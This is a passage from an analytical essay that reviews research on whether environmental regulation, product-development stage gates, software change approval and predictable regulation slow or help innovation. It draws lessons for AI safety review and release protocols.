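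The best-known exception is Berman and Bui's *Environmental Regulation and Productivity* (2001), which covers American oil refineries between 1987 and 1995. Refineries around Los Angeles faced stricter air rules than refineries elsewhere, yet they were significantly more productive. However, the result concerns one industry in one region, and a refinery that replaces old equipment to cut emissions may also become more productive, an opportunity many other plants don't have.

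Greenstone, List and Syverson (2012) used a far broader sample in *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing*. Under the Clean Air Act, plants face stricter rules in counties that miss federal air-quality standards, so the economists could compare plants across counties and over time. Productivity at polluting plants that stayed open was about 2.6 percent lower under the stricter rules. After correcting for plants that closed and for price changes that disguise a fall in output, they estimated the loss at about 4.8 percent. However, rules on carbon monoxide seemed to raise productivity, especially at refineries, so Berman and Bui's result may well hold for refineries but not for manufacturing as a whole.

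*Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2020) reports a larger loss. China's government judges local officials partly by readings from water-quality stations, which detect pollution only from upstream. Officials therefore enforce pollution rules more strictly on factories just upstream of a station and largely ignore those just downstream. Productivity was about a quarter lower at the upstream polluters than at their downstream neighbors. The two groups are otherwise much alike, which makes it unusually easy to attribute the difference to enforcement. However, the study tests badly designed enforcement, and Porter never claimed that regulation of that kind would pay for itself.

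Lanoie and co-authors used the same survey of more than 4,000 facilities in seven industrialized countries to estimate how much environmental innovation a facility's regulation would lead to, and then whether that innovation improved business performance. It did, but regulation also harmed performance directly, and this harm was larger than the gain from innovation. The results support the weak hypothesis and count against the strong one.

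The estimated effect of regulation on productivity may depend on how much time a study allows. Many studies compare regulation and productivity in the same year, which leaves firms no time to innovate in response. An earlier study by Lanoie and co-authors, covering 17 manufacturing industries in Quebec, allowed for delays of up to four years. Ambec and colleagues report that in that study, stricter regulation lowered productivity in the first year, raised it slightly in the second, and had more than made up the loss by the third and fourth. The gains were larger in industries with more outside competition.

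The effect is harder to find in Europe. Rubashkina, Galeotti and Verdolini (2014), in *Environmental Regulation and Competitiveness*, studied manufacturing between 1997 and 2009. They looked at all patents, so that a rise in green inventions at the expense of others would not count as a gain. Patents rose with regulation, but productivity did not change detectably. *Causal Impact Of European Union Emission Trading Scheme On Firm Behaviour* (2021) matches German manufacturers in the carbon market with similar firms outside it. The regulated firms did better economically in the market's first phase, but a year-by-year analysis shows a significant gain only in the first year. An early gain that fades is the opposite of the Quebec pattern, and this one came too soon for most inventions to have caused it. The firms may have started using their existing equipment better.

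The effect of regulation on productivity also depends on the kind of innovation it prompts. A Dutch study by Van Leeuwen and Mohnen (2017), which *Industrial symbiosis* (2024) summarizes, found that productivity rose when regulation led firms to use fewer resources but tended to fall when they innovated only to reduce pollution. This fits Porter and van der Linde's preference for redesigning a process over adding a filter.

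The largest study of individual firms is by Albrizio, Koźluk and Zipperer (2017), whose results appear in the OECD's *Productivity growth, environmental policies and the Porter Hypothesis*. They used over a million observations of manufacturing firms in 11 countries between 2000 and 2009. They related each firm's productivity growth to the average tightening of national environmental policy over the preceding three years, giving more weight to polluting industries. The effect of tightening depends on how far a firm lags behind the most productive 5 percent in its industry worldwide. In one version of their estimates, the effect is proportional to 0.34 − 0.18 × *gap*, where *gap* is the firm's distance from those leaders. Productivity growth therefore rises for firms at the frontier, but the gain shrinks as the gap widens and becomes a loss beyond a gap of about 1.9.

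About a fifth of firms were close enough to the frontier to gain. The least productive half lost, and the remaining 30 percent or so saw no clear change. The OECD summary suggests that leading firms have more money for research and better access to finance and new technology. Market-based policies also harmed productivity less than other kinds, which further supports the narrow hypothesis.

The study doesn't show that Anthropic or OpenAI, as leaders in their field, would be among the firms that gain. It compares manufacturers with others in their own industry, most of which were far from the frontier, whereas the companies with strict AI protocols compete mainly with one another. *Does green innovation crowd out other innovation of firms?* also found that the most productive firms had better uses for their research money than green projects.

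### Why countries do better than firms

Cohen and Tubb (2018), in *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness*, pooled over 2,000 estimates of regulation's effect on productivity and competitiveness from 103 publications. The estimates varied widely in direction and strength, and were most likely to be statistically insignificant, meaning indistinguishable from zero. Positive effects were more likely in studies of states, regions and countries than in studies of plants, firms and industries, but insignificant results were still the most likely there.

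Cohen and Tubb regard this as consistent with the strong hypothesis, because strict but flexible rules might make a country more competitive over time. The pattern also fits explanations less favorable to the hypothesis. An insignificant estimate can mean that a rule cost almost nothing, that it cost some firms a lot and helped others, or that the data were too noisy to tell. The pattern does undermine the claim that environmental rules usually damage competitiveness seriously, since serious damage should have shown up more often.

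A country can gain even when none of its existing firms does. Suppose an industry has two firms with equal numbers of workers. Each worker produces 12 units a day at one firm and 8 at the other, for an average of 10. A new rule lowers output per worker by 5 percent at both, to 11.4 and 7.6. If both firms stay open, the average falls to 9.5. If the weaker firm closes and its workers all move to the stronger one, where they produce as much as the workers already there, the average rises to 11.4, which is 14 percent higher than before the rule.

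The OECD study found signs of this process. In its industry-level data from 17 countries, tighter policy raised productivity growth in the most advanced industries and lowered it in none, even though half of individual firms lost. The least productive firms were also less likely to survive. National figures include other gains that a study of polluting firms would miss, such as sales by companies that make pollution-control equipment. Regulation may not explain the whole pattern, because rich countries can afford strict rules and are productive for many other reasons.

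Reviews disagree about how general the national advantage is. *A Meta-Analysis of the Relationship between Environmental Regulations and Competitiveness*, which covers 30 studies, reports a moderately positive relationship on average, stronger in polluting industries, with no significant difference between levels of analysis. It carries less weight than Cohen and Tubb's work, which covers 103 publications, but it is a reason not to treat the country-level advantage as settled.

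More recent national evidence is also mixed. Mansouri and Tounsi, in *Market-based environmental regulation and competitiveness* (2026), studied 48 countries from 1995 to 2021. They found that environmental taxes raised productivity and research investment in developed economies and had little effect in developing ones, while public spending on the environment lowered productivity in both. To separate the effect of taxes from other influences, they used past carbon emissions and women's political empowerment to predict a country's environmental tax levels. This works only if neither affects productivity in any other way, which is hard to believe of either.

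Simple counts of the literature show more support for the weak hypothesis than for the strong one, but they differ on the narrow one. Lah and Kotnik (2025), in *Empirical evaluation of the Porter hypothesis*, examined the 84 most-cited papers published from 2016 to 2022. In these papers, researchers confirmed the weak hypothesis most often and rejected the strong and narrow ones far more often. *Mapping the Evolving Landscape of Porter Hypothesis*, a review of 1,035 publications from 1993 to 2025, reports consistent support for the weak and narrow versions and context-dependent support for the strong one. Reviewers could easily reach opposite conclusions about the narrow version because few studies test it directly and researchers disagree about what makes a rule flexible.

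### Problems with the measurements

Researchers have no direct measure of how strict a rule is. Many use compliance spending, as Jaffe and Palmer did, but a firm with an old plant may spend a lot to meet an easy standard. A firm that redesigns its process to stop polluting may report almost no compliance spending and so look lightly regulated. This is a serious flaw in a test of the Porter hypothesis, because the most successful response to a rule is the most likely to be missed by this measure. Jaffe and Palmer acknowledged the problem and for that reason declined to call their work a test of the hypothesis.

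The alternatives also have faults. The OECD index records policies but not their enforcement. Surveys record how strict managers think a rule is, and managers of struggling companies may well find the same rule harsher. Neither compliance spending nor a general index measures whether a rule was well designed, which was a condition of Porter's argument from the start. Ambec and colleagues cite a review by Leena Lankoski, who notes that researchers have identified 50 or more problems of method or measurement in this field.

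Studying only the firms that remain after a rule takes effect can understate its harm, because the firms that suffered most may have closed. In the American plant data, correcting for closures and prices nearly doubled the estimated harm. Relocation can also distort estimates. VoxChina's *Can Environmental Regulation Enhance Productivity?* points out that a company with several plants may shift production from a regulated region to an unregulated one. A researcher who compares the two regions would then count the shift as a loss in one and a gain in the other, and overstate the rule's harm to the company as a whole.

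Published studies may also be a biased sample of the studies researchers carried out, because clear results are easier to publish than null ones and a famous hypothesis attracts people who would like to confirm it. Lah and Kotnik's count is especially vulnerable to this bias because they chose papers by how often they were cited. Cohen and Tubb found many insignificant estimates, so the bias can't be overwhelming, but it is a reason to discount small positive averages.

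Patents are a weak measure of success even when researchers assign them to the right industry. Herzer notes that firms can't patent every innovation and don't patent every one they could. A patent also doesn't show that anyone used the invention or that it saved money. Patent counts would be an even weaker measure for AI safety, because a developer may publish a new testing method or keep it secret instead of patenting it.

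### An argument from this evidence to AI

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the environmental literature to argue that societies need not trade safety for progress in AI. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term Regulation Sacrifice for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win an AI race. This belief assumes that rules add enough cost or delay to affect the race. Abiri rejects that assumption and concludes that how governments regulate "matters far more than whether" they do.

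The argument combines several claims, and the environmental evidence supports some of them much better than others.

| Claim | Environmental evidence |
|---|---|
| Rules prompt innovation | Strong, for inventions that serve the purpose of the rule |
| Rules do little harm to competitiveness | Fair on average, but some polluting plants lost a good deal of productivity |
| The design of a rule matters | Fair, though studies conflict over which designs work better |
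| Well-designed rules increase progress overall | Weak, with gains in some industries and among leading firms |
| The same is true of AI | None |

The first two rows are enough to rebut the claim that any safety rule must cripple an industry, and Abiri is right to use them. Cohen and Tubb's results are hard to reconcile with that claim. The further step from "rules usually do little measurable harm" to "well-designed rules help" is harder to justify. Abiri credits findings from fifty-eight international studies to Cohen and Tubb, but they covered 103 publications and mostly found insignificant effects. The number matches the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, which measured green innovation rather than competitiveness.

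Abiri also cites the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD as proof that environmental standards did not destroy the auto industry. Even if the standards explain their success, the two companies grew partly by taking business from older carmakers. The example shows how an industry or a country can gain from a rule, as the OECD study found, but it gives an established company little reason to expect that it will gain too.

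The evidence Abiri presents as specific to AI is thinner. It includes a survey in which 57 percent of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main catalyst for growth in digital assets, a category that includes cryptocurrencies. That has little to do with the speed of AI development. One version of the article also reports that Chinese regulators held back Baidu's ERNIE-Bot for roughly six months while they completed a mandatory security assessment. The case shows, as Abiri argues, that China is no regulatory paradise for developers, but it is also an example of a safety rule causing a long delay.

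Another part of the argument is that leads in AI don't last. Abiri cites Stanford data in which the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9.3 percent to 1.7 percent in 13 months. For a country, this may be a good reason not to give up safety for a temporary advantage. A company might conclude the reverse, because if its lead over a rival is worth a few months of extra sales, a delay of a few months can use up the whole lead.

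### Differences between a factory and an AI developer

None of these studies measures how long products take to develop. A paper mill can usually go on selling paper while it installs new equipment, so the cost of a rule shows up in materials, wages and output. An AI developer that holds back a finished model earns nothing from it until release. The delay could cost the developer more than everything it spends on safeguards, and productivity figures from manufacturing include very little of this kind of cost.

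Product cycles are also much shorter in AI. In Quebec, firms saw the main gains only in the third or fourth year. An AI developer releases several models in that time, and the rule may not last that long. Anthropic, for example, dropped its commitment to pause after less than two and a half years. Short cycles could also help, because engineers can improve a classifier far faster than a mill can rebuild its machinery. The offsets might therefore arrive within months, although the Quebec results provide no evidence of this.

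American air regulations in the 1970s were stricter for new power plants than for existing ones, and utilities responded by keeping their old plants longer. A safety protocol that puts heavy requirements on each new model but few on models already in use may give a developer the same incentive. The developer might extend an old model with more tools and post-training to avoid the review that a new one would need.

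AI risk is much harder to measure than air pollution. Two inspectors measuring sulfur dioxide will get about the same answer, whereas some of Anthropic's threshold assessments rest partly on subjective judgment. Without an agreed unit, a government can't tax AI risk or issue tradable permits for it, so the market-based policies that perform best in the work of Herzer and the OECD economists are mostly unavailable. Performance standards remain possible, but only for dangers that testers can measure, such as how often a jailbreak gets past a classifier. For other dangers, a rule has to prescribe a procedure, and the environmental evidence is least encouraging for prescriptive rules, at least on productivity.

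The small number of AI companies makes the question hard to settle with AI data. The OECD study had over a million observations, while only twelve AI developers had published frameworks by the end of 2025. These developers also chose their own rules, so a link between strict protocols and fast growth would not show which caused the other. The European carbon market allowed a better comparison because its criteria covered some firms and excluded similar ones. AI laws that apply above a revenue threshold also separate firms this way, but hardly any frontier developers have revenue near the threshold.

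Finally, many of the benefits of AI safeguards go to people outside the company. The same is true of clean air, and studies of firms' productivity leave out the lives it saves. But the factories in Porter's examples also saved on materials, whereas a developer makes no similar saving when it prevents someone from using its model to make a weapon. A study of the developer's productivity would therefore include the cost of the safeguard but almost none of the benefit.

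## Studies of stage-gate product development and software release approval

Management researchers have studied how long new products take to develop, which the environmental studies left out, by comparing projects that companies run in different ways. Their evidence comes from computers, cars, other manufactured goods and business software, not from frontier AI. The checkpoints in these studies also differ in purpose from AI safety rules, because companies adopted them mostly to avoid spending money on products that would fail.

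### How a stage-gate process works

Robert Cooper named the best-known method "stage-gate". In *Stage-gate systems* (Cooper, 1990), a company divides development into stages, such as investigating an idea, writing a business case, building the product, testing it and launching it. Before each stage is a gate, where senior managers decide whether to continue the project, stop it, put it on hold or send it back for more work. The team brings agreed results, such as test data or a cost estimate, and the managers judge them against criteria they set beforehand. If they approve, they also release money and staff for the next stage.

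An AI safety protocol has parts similar to those of a stage-gate process. Capability tests supply the results, a threshold is the criterion, and the sign-off before release is a gate. But managers at a stage-gate meeting also ask whether the product will sell, and asking this accounts for much of the time that a gate saves.

Suppose that a company has one team and three ideas. Each idea takes 12 months to develop, and only one will become a product worth selling. If the team has to finish all three to find out which, the work takes 36 months. If a gate after three months stops the two bad projects, the work takes 18 months, or 19.5 if each of the three reviews takes two weeks. The gate saves the company 16.5 months overall, even though its review adds two weeks to the successful project. A study that covers only finished products will not capture this saving, because it comes from the projects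 that were stopped.

Safety gates probably free up fewer resources for AI developers than stage gates do in product development, because developers train few frontier models and a safety gate stops a model for being dangerous, not for being a poor product. The closest match to a product stage gate is the small experiments researchers run before a large training run, where dropping a bad idea early frees up chips and people.

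Gates can also save time by catching faults while they are quick to fix. If a developer finds a serious problem in its training data after a 60-day pre-training run, it may have to repeat the run. A four-day check beforehand saves time overall if it prevents a repeat more than once in every 15 runs. Such a check is much more likely to save time here than in ordinary software, where engineers can often fix a fault and rebuild the program within hours. However, a check before training can only catch faults that show up by then. Testers can inspect a dataset in advance, but they can't find out exactly what a model is able to do until some version of it exists.

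### Claims by the people who sell the method

In *The Stage-Gate Model*, Cooper calls Stage-Gate a "proven system" that consistently turns companies' best ideas into profitable products. Stage-Gate is a registered trademark, and Cooper has a commercial interest in it. His research has appeared in academic journals and is worth considering, but such a general claim needs support from people who don't sell the product. Reviews don't always provide that independent support. *Structuring and managing the new product development process*, for example, states that a structured process raises the success rate of new products, and cites Cooper as its source.

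In *Best Practices in the Idea-to-Launch*, a study of 211 businesses, Cooper acknowledges a lack of hard evidence about which ways of governing projects work. In an earlier article, he wrote that the gate systems then in use were too time-consuming and bureaucratic. He was proposing a newer version, so he had a reason to criticize the old one, but other researchers have made the same complaint.

### Independent studies of development speed

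The broadest independent evidence links formal processes to faster product development. *Understanding Antecedents of New Product Development Speed* (Chen, Damanpour and Reilly, 2010) combined earlier studies of 17 factors that might affect how fast a company develops products. How a company organized its process and team predicted speed more consistently than its strategy or the type of project did. According to a later review, *Accelerating the Innovation Process* (Ellwood, Grimshaw and Pandza, 2017), 12 of the 17 factors were statistically significant, including all four that concern process: having a formal process, overlapping tasks, repeating design cycles and learning. Emphasizing speed was among the five that were not significant.

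This is evidence against the idea that formal procedure always slows people down, but it doesn't show that a company will speed up by adding gates. A formal process may be common at well-managed companies, and Ellwood and colleagues note that much of the list would help with almost any management task. Chen and colleagues found that the results varied with how researchers measured speed and where their data came from. A company can also have a formal process in which nobody has the power to stop a project.

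*Accelerating adaptive processes* (Eisenhardt and Tabrizi, 1995) studied 72 projects at 36 computer companies in Asia, Europe and the United States to find which kinds of procedure speed up product development. It compared two approaches. The compression approach treats development as a predictable series of steps, so the company plans the steps, hands some to suppliers and overlaps the rest. The experiential approach treats development as uncertain, so the team tries many designs, tests often and checks its progress at frequent milestones under a powerful leader.

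The experiential approach was associated with faster development. Compression was associated with faster development only in mature parts of the industry, and spending time on planning did not speed projects up. These findings don't count against checkpoints, since frequent milestones were part of the faster approach. At a milestone, unlike at a gate, the team usually keeps working while it reviews its progress.

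Later studies disagree about almost every one of these practices. *Managerial Decision Making in Project Acceleration*, by Cankurtaran, Langerak and Hultink, collects their results. Of three studies of planning, two found that it sped projects up, one of them co-written by Cooper, and the third found no clear effect. Testing sped up projects in two studies and slowed them in a third, by Kessler and Chakrabarti (1999). Kessler and Chakrabarti's study also suggests a reason for the disagreement, because most of the practices affected incremental projects, which improve an existing product, differently from radical ones.

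| Practice | Incremental projects | Radical projects |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Slower | Faster |
| Frequent milestones | No clear effect | Faster |
| Powerful project leader | Slower | Faster |
| Rewards for meeting the schedule | Faster | No clear effect |
| Computer-aided design | No clear effect | Slower |

A plausible explanation is that another test teaches a team little about a small change to a familiar product and only adds work, but keeps a team making something unfamiliar from building on wrong guesses. The pattern isn't reliable enough to be a general rule, though. In another of the studies, testing helped when uncertainty about the project cleared up slowly and had no clear effect when it cleared up fast. Repeated redesign slowed both kinds of project.

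The engineering behind a new frontier AI model may be fairly incremental, with much the same training recipe as the last one, yet the model may gain abilities that nobody predicted. Developers are therefore more likely to learn something from testing for dangerous abilities than from a routine check of the training software.

### Strict gates and flexible ones

The strongest evidence against gates comes from Sethi and Iqbal's *Stage-Gate Controls, Learning Failure, and Adverse Effect on Novel New Products* (2008), a survey of 120 projects that used the Stage-Gate process. Projects became more inflexible when managers repeatedly applied strict, objective criteria. Inflexible teams then failed to learn during the project, especially when the technology around them was changing fast, and novel products sold worse as a result.

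Cooper has rejected the common view that his method is rigid, for instance in *Perspective*, an update on how it should work. He had also proposed a remedy, "fuzzy gates," at which managers can approve a project conditionally, for example by letting a team start building a product before one missing test result arrives. Sethi and Iqbal found that conditional approval did not reduce the harm from strict criteria. Perhaps a team gains little freedom if it still has to satisfy the same criteria a month later.

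The study measured market performance, not speed, and every project in it used gates, so it can't show how the same products would have done without them. Its criteria were also commercial, and a criterion such as expected sales can lock a team into the product it first described, because any change of plan puts the forecast in doubt. A safety criterion such as "outsiders can't get weapons instructions out of the model" leaves the team free to change nearly everything else. The finding is a better argument against fixing the details of tests and safeguards years ahead than against fixing the level of safety.

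Software companies moved further, toward agile development, in which a team works in short cycles and revises its plan after each. In *Developing products on "Internet time"*, MacCormack, Verganti and Iansiti compared 29 completed projects from the early internet software industry and found that those with more flexible processes performed better. They contrasted this flexible approach with the stage-gate model, but a company can combine the two by keeping a few gates for the large decisions and letting the team work in short cycles between them.

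The evidence on such combinations is encouraging but thin. *Modified stage-gate(r) regimes in new product development* surveyed 72 engineering managers in the car industry, nearly half of whom said their companies used a traditional Stage-Gate process. Companies that modified their formal process did so to make it more efficient, and the survey found no significant loss of novelty in their products. These findings rely on managers' own accounts of changes their companies had chosen to make. Paluch, Antons and colleagues introduce a set of studies comparing agile with conventional development, and discuss the trade-offs between the two.

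Cooper himself now thinks many gates are too slow. Cooper and Zhao (2026), in *New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World*, argue that AI has shortened development cycles while many companies still make decisions with systems designed for slower development. A two-week review lengthens a one-year project by about 4 percent, but a six-week project by a third.

### Outside approval of software changes

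Approval can be studied more closely in software, because teams release changes often and can count how many go wrong. DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research group at Google Cloud, surveys people who build and run software. DevOps is a way of working in which the people who write software and those who run it work closely together and aim to release small changes quickly and reliably. DORA's *State of DevOps 2019* sorted respondents into four groups, from low to elite performers, by how often they released changes, how long a change took to reach users, how quickly they restored service after a failure and what share of their changes failed.

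Respondents were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers if their companies required a senior manager or an outside body, such as a change advisory board, to approve significant changes. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with a lower failure rate, the benefit for which supporters of such boards accept some delay. By contrast, respondents who knew what steps a change had to go through, and were confident of getting it approved in good time, were 1.8 times as likely to be in the elite group.

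DORA also found support for an explanation of why approval might not prevent failures. More approvals slow the process, so teams release larger batches of changes less often. If a team makes five changes a day and a board meets every ten working days, 50 changes go out together. When something breaks, engineers must search 50 possible causes instead of the five in a daily release, and the changes may interact in ways nobody tested.

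The survey predates the widespread use of AI coding tools, which make the problem of batches more pressing. If coding agents raise the team's output to 50 changes a day, the board has 500 to review at each meeting. It can delay them or approve them without really looking. DORA's preferred alternative, review by another member of the team, has the same problem if a person has to read every change. Yet the need for some review grows, because the engineer who submits the code may not have read it closely. A second AI system could review the code, but it might miss the same mistakes as the first.

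### Why the survey can't show that boards cause delay

DORA describes its result in causal language. Its 2019 report concludes that adding approvals after a failed release "will make things worse," and its guidance, *Streamlining change approval*, refers to the "negative impact" of outside approval. The data can't support such a firm conclusion, because DORA surveyed each respondent once and looked for correlations between the answers.

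Poor performance may lead companies to set up boards. DORA observes that organizations often respond to bad releases by adding approvals. A company that did this would have both a board and poor results, even if the board had done no harm. A third factor could also cause both. For example, old, tangled software is slow to change and likely to break, which gives managers a reason to want a board. DORA checked whether industry and company size affected its results, but neither measures how tangled a company's software is or how much damage a failure would do.

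A hidden difference of this kind could even make a useful board look harmful. Suppose 20 percent of changes to payment software fail without a board and 15 percent fail with one, while 10 percent of changes to shopping websites fail without one. If every payment company has a board and no shopping site does, a survey will find a higher failure rate with boards (15 percent) than without them (10 percent), even though the boards prevented a quarter of the failures at payment companies.

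The choice of respondents may also have skewed the results. DORA asked people to pass the survey on to their contacts, and says that its sample is probably limited to organizations familiar with DevOps, a movement in which many people already dislike approval boards. Each respondent reported on both the approval process and the team's performance, so someone frustrated with work might give poor marks to both. DORA also describes its earlier research inconsistently. It says in one sentence that heavy approval processes were negatively correlated with failure rates, which would mean fewer failures, but in the next paragraph it cites the same research as showing no such benefit.

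A company could get better evidence by removing the board for some randomly chosen teams and comparing them with the rest. It would still be wrong to dismiss the survey. A board that meets every two weeks is likely to cause delays, and boards exist to prevent failures, so the lack of any visible benefit is a problem for their supporters.

The larger difficulty is applying the finding to AI. A failed software change usually causes an outage that engineers can reverse, and DORA counted how many changes failed, not how much harm each failure did. A review of a frontier model is meant to prevent rare and possibly irreversible disasters, and a board could do that well without changing the number of everyday faults. DORA also left boards a role in major business decisions, such as weighing an earlier release against greater risk. Releasing a frontier model is much more like one of those decisions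 than like a routine code change.

### What separates fast gates from slow ones

These studies suggest several ways to keep a gate from causing unnecessary delay, but some apply to AI much better than others. DORA's advice, for example, depends on small changes that engineers can undo, whereas a pre-training run is one enormous change that is expensive to repeat.

Setting criteria in advance carries over well to AI development when testers can measure the result. Chen and colleagues found that clear goals were among the significant factors in their analysis, and Ellwood and colleagues cite studies warning senior managers not to tinker with a project's goals after agreeing them. An AI developer that sets its criteria before training still needs a way to replace a test that later models make useless, or it will face the inflexibility that Sethi and Iqbal found.

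The most useful lesson for a training run is probably to test alongside development. Cankurtaran and colleagues collected results from eight studies of overlapping development tasks. Overlap was associated with faster development in six and had no clear effect in the other two, though one study found that it helped less when the technology was uncertain. An AI developer saves copies of a model during training, and testers can examine a copy while training continues. Pausing for a three-day test adds three days to the run. If the developer keeps training instead, and one test in 20 leads it to discard the work done since the copy was saved, it loses an average of about four hours per test.

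Continuing to train a model during a test is reasonable only if the danger comes from using the model and not from training it. Testing a partly trained model also can't replace testing the finished one, because post-training can bring out abilities that earlier tests missed. Some testing therefore has to wait until the end, even if the safeguards are ready by then.

Automation helps most with checks that testers repeat. DORA suggests automatically blocking software changes that would raise computing costs above a set limit. A developer could similarly run a standard set of biology or hacking questions on every saved copy of a model and alert a person only when the scores rise sharply. But trials that measure how much a model helps novices need human participants and can't run every night. Automated tests also miss problems that arise only in real use. Similarly, DORA says that serious failures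 in ordinary software often come from interactions between parts that each seem to be working normally.

Giving authority to people close to the work is the hardest lesson to apply. Chen and colleagues found that teams with more decision-making power developed products faster, but a later study cited by Ellwood and colleagues found a curved relationship, so more autonomy isn't always better. For software, DORA recommends approval by a teammate. That makes sense when the team can repair its mistakes in an evening, but much less sense when the team badly wants to release a model and strangers would suffer most of the harm. A company also can't recall a model's weights once someone has stolen them.

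A developer could avoid most of the delay and keep the reviewer independent by having someone outside the product team, with the authority to stop a release, follow the model from the start of training. That reviewer would already know the evidence when the decision came, whereas a board that meets only at the end has to learn it while the release is on hold. However, a reviewer who spends months with a team may come to share its hopes for the model.

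The last lesson is to match the amount of review to the risk. Most decisions at an AI developer, such as a change to internal code or a small experiment, are easy to reverse and need only a light check. Starting a large pre-training run, giving employees access to a new model and releasing it to the public are rarer and harder to undo, so a few days of review would do little harm compared with a serious mistake. Ellwood and colleagues discuss a study of drug development that similarly recommends setting fixed dates only for strategic milestones.

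Capability thresholds already apply this principle, since they reserve the strictest safeguards for the most capable models. But someone has to estimate a model's risk before deciding how carefully to review it. Small changes are usually safe in ordinary software, whereas a few days of additional post-training can make an AI model much better at hacking. A rule that based the level of review on how much work went into a model would therefore give some of the riskiest changes the lightest review.

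## Studies of predictable and unpredictable regulation

In DORA's software survey, teams did better when they knew which steps a change had to go through and expected a timely answer. Economists study the same idea in government regulation as regulatory certainty, which is how well a firm can predict what a rule will require, how long approval will take and whether the rule will last. Many people in AI policy believe that a rule known in advance costs less than an equally strict one that officials apply case by case.

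An example with invented figures shows why this could be true. A company has to set a launch date before a government review starts. Under a published rule, every review takes 30 days, so the company plans to launch on day 30. Under case-by-case review, half the reviews take 10 days and half take 50. The average is still 30 days, but a company that can't risk missing its date has to plan for day 50, which is 20 days later than under the published rule. If the company could launch at short notice, the uncertainty would not delay it on average. The delay therefore depends on how much a company has to arrange in advance.

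The best evidence on the claim comes from medicine and energy.

### Medical devices and published guidance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve high-risk medical devices, such as pacemakers, before companies can sell them. Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, studied 847 of these devices, submitted between 1977 and 2007 in 249 narrow categories called product codes. The first device in a category spent 7.2 months (34 percent) longer under review than the first rival submitted after its approval. The published version, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), gives the same figures and estimates the cost of the delay at more than 7 percent of the total cost of bringing a device to market.

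Drugs showed the opposite pattern, with earlier products getting slightly quicker reviews. The FDA has regulated drugs for far longer than devices, and nearly all drugs go through the same three phases of trials. Device companies, by contrast, often don't know what kind of trial the agency will accept.

The longer wait might reflect the time reviewers need to understand a new technology. Stern could test this on heart devices because the FDA sometimes creates a new product code for technology it already knows, as it did for implanted defibrillators with two electrodes instead of one. The first device in a code still waited five to seven months longer, while being the first to use a technology made no detectable difference. But the estimate for new technology is so imprecise that the test could have missed an effect of several months.

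Stern then looked at how review times changed after the FDA published guidance for four groups of heart devices between 2008 and 2010. The guidance set out what an application should contain and how reviewers would judge it. The average review time for drug-coated stents, which hold arteries open, fell from 15.4 months to 8.8, and the averages for the other three groups fell by 2.8 to 5.5 months. When Stern matched the devices with similar ones for which the FDA never issued guidance, guidance was associated with reviews that were 6.1 months, or 41 percent, shorter.

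This is the most direct evidence for the claim, but it is weaker than the percentage makes it look. Only 15 devices were submitted after the guidance, and the FDA chose which groups of devices to write it for. Stern ended the main sample in 2007 because later data would include only the fastest approvals. All 15 of these devices came after 2007, so some of the slowest approvals may be missing.

The study also can't show that the FDA was equally strict before and after the guidance. Guidance might have shortened reviews partly by reducing the evidence the FDA expected. Strictness matters, because *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) found that when the FDA loosened its rules for some established types of device, companies produced more and better technology, and the prices of procedures using it fell.

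Even so, Stern's results suggest that a published rule saves little time if nobody has said what counts as enough evidence. The first AI developer to reach a new capability threshold is in much the same position as the first company in a product code. The developer's testers may know exactly what the threshold is but still have to work out with the model's reviewers which experiments would provide enough evidence.

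### Deadlines for drug reviews

A company may know what to submit to a regulator but not when it will get an answer. In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency accepted deadlines for its reviews. By 2008, it was promising to decide on 90 percent of applications within ten months, or within six months for priority drugs. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

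The deadlines don't explain all of the speedup, because the fees also paid for more reviewers. The FDA can also meet a deadline without approving a product, by telling the company to collect more evidence.

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compares the safety of drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a review deadline with that of drugs it approved at other times. The odds that a company later withdrew a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high in the first group. This estimate is very uncertain (95 percent confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8) because few drugs are ever withdrawn. Drugs approved just before a deadline were also more likely to receive a serious safety warning later.

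Reviewers may have rushed to finish on time. Or difficult drugs may take longest to review and so cluster near the deadline, in which case they might have caused problems on any schedule. The FDA disputed the study, and Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported that the agency was preparing a rebuttal.

The study is a reason to be careful with fixed review periods for AI models. A deadline gives the developer a date to plan around, but it doesn't reduce the testing required. If the testers can't finish in time, they either approve a model they don't fully understand or make the developer wait anyway. More testers would help with both problems, as more reviewers probably did at the FDA.

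### Renewable energy and the fear of reversal

Many American states require electricity suppliers to get a minimum share of their power from renewable sources. A wind farm built to meet such a requirement can't be moved, and it loses much of its value if the state drops the requirement. Fabrizio (2013), in *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment*, studied whether companies invested less in states where they had more reason to expect this.

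Fabrizio couldn't measure that expectation directly, so she used each state's record on a different policy. Between 1996 and 2001, 24 states passed laws opening their electricity industries to competition, and eight later repealed them. An earlier presentation of the research, *Investments Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2011), compares new renewable capacity before and after states adopted their renewable requirements.

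| States | Before the requirement | After the requirement | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier repeal | 28 megawatts a year | 204 megawatts a year | 176 |
| Earlier repeal | 45 megawatts a year | 108 megawatts a year | 63 |

One state raised the raw averages a lot by adding 1,585 megawatts a year, nearly twice as much as the next. But after Fabrizio adjusted for electricity prices, politics and lasting differences between states, the requirements still had a clear effect only in states without a repeal. Her more persuasive result is that a history of repeal reduced investment aimed at meeting a state's own requirement, but not investment aimed at demand elsewhere in the region. If the states with repeals had just been bad places to build, both kinds of investment should have been lower.

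The eight states may still have differed in ways the data don't capture. The policy also created customers for the companies it affected, so they had reason to fear its repeal, whereas an AI developer might welcome the repeal of a safety rule.

The finding applies more closely to spending on safeguards. A classifier built for one threshold, a little like a wind farm built for one state's requirement, may be worth much less if the threshold changes. A developer that expects a rule to disappear within a year has good reason to do the minimum and wait, which would also delay any innovation offset. If the rule is certain to last, the developer loses option value but can at least plan for it.

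### Nuclear construction

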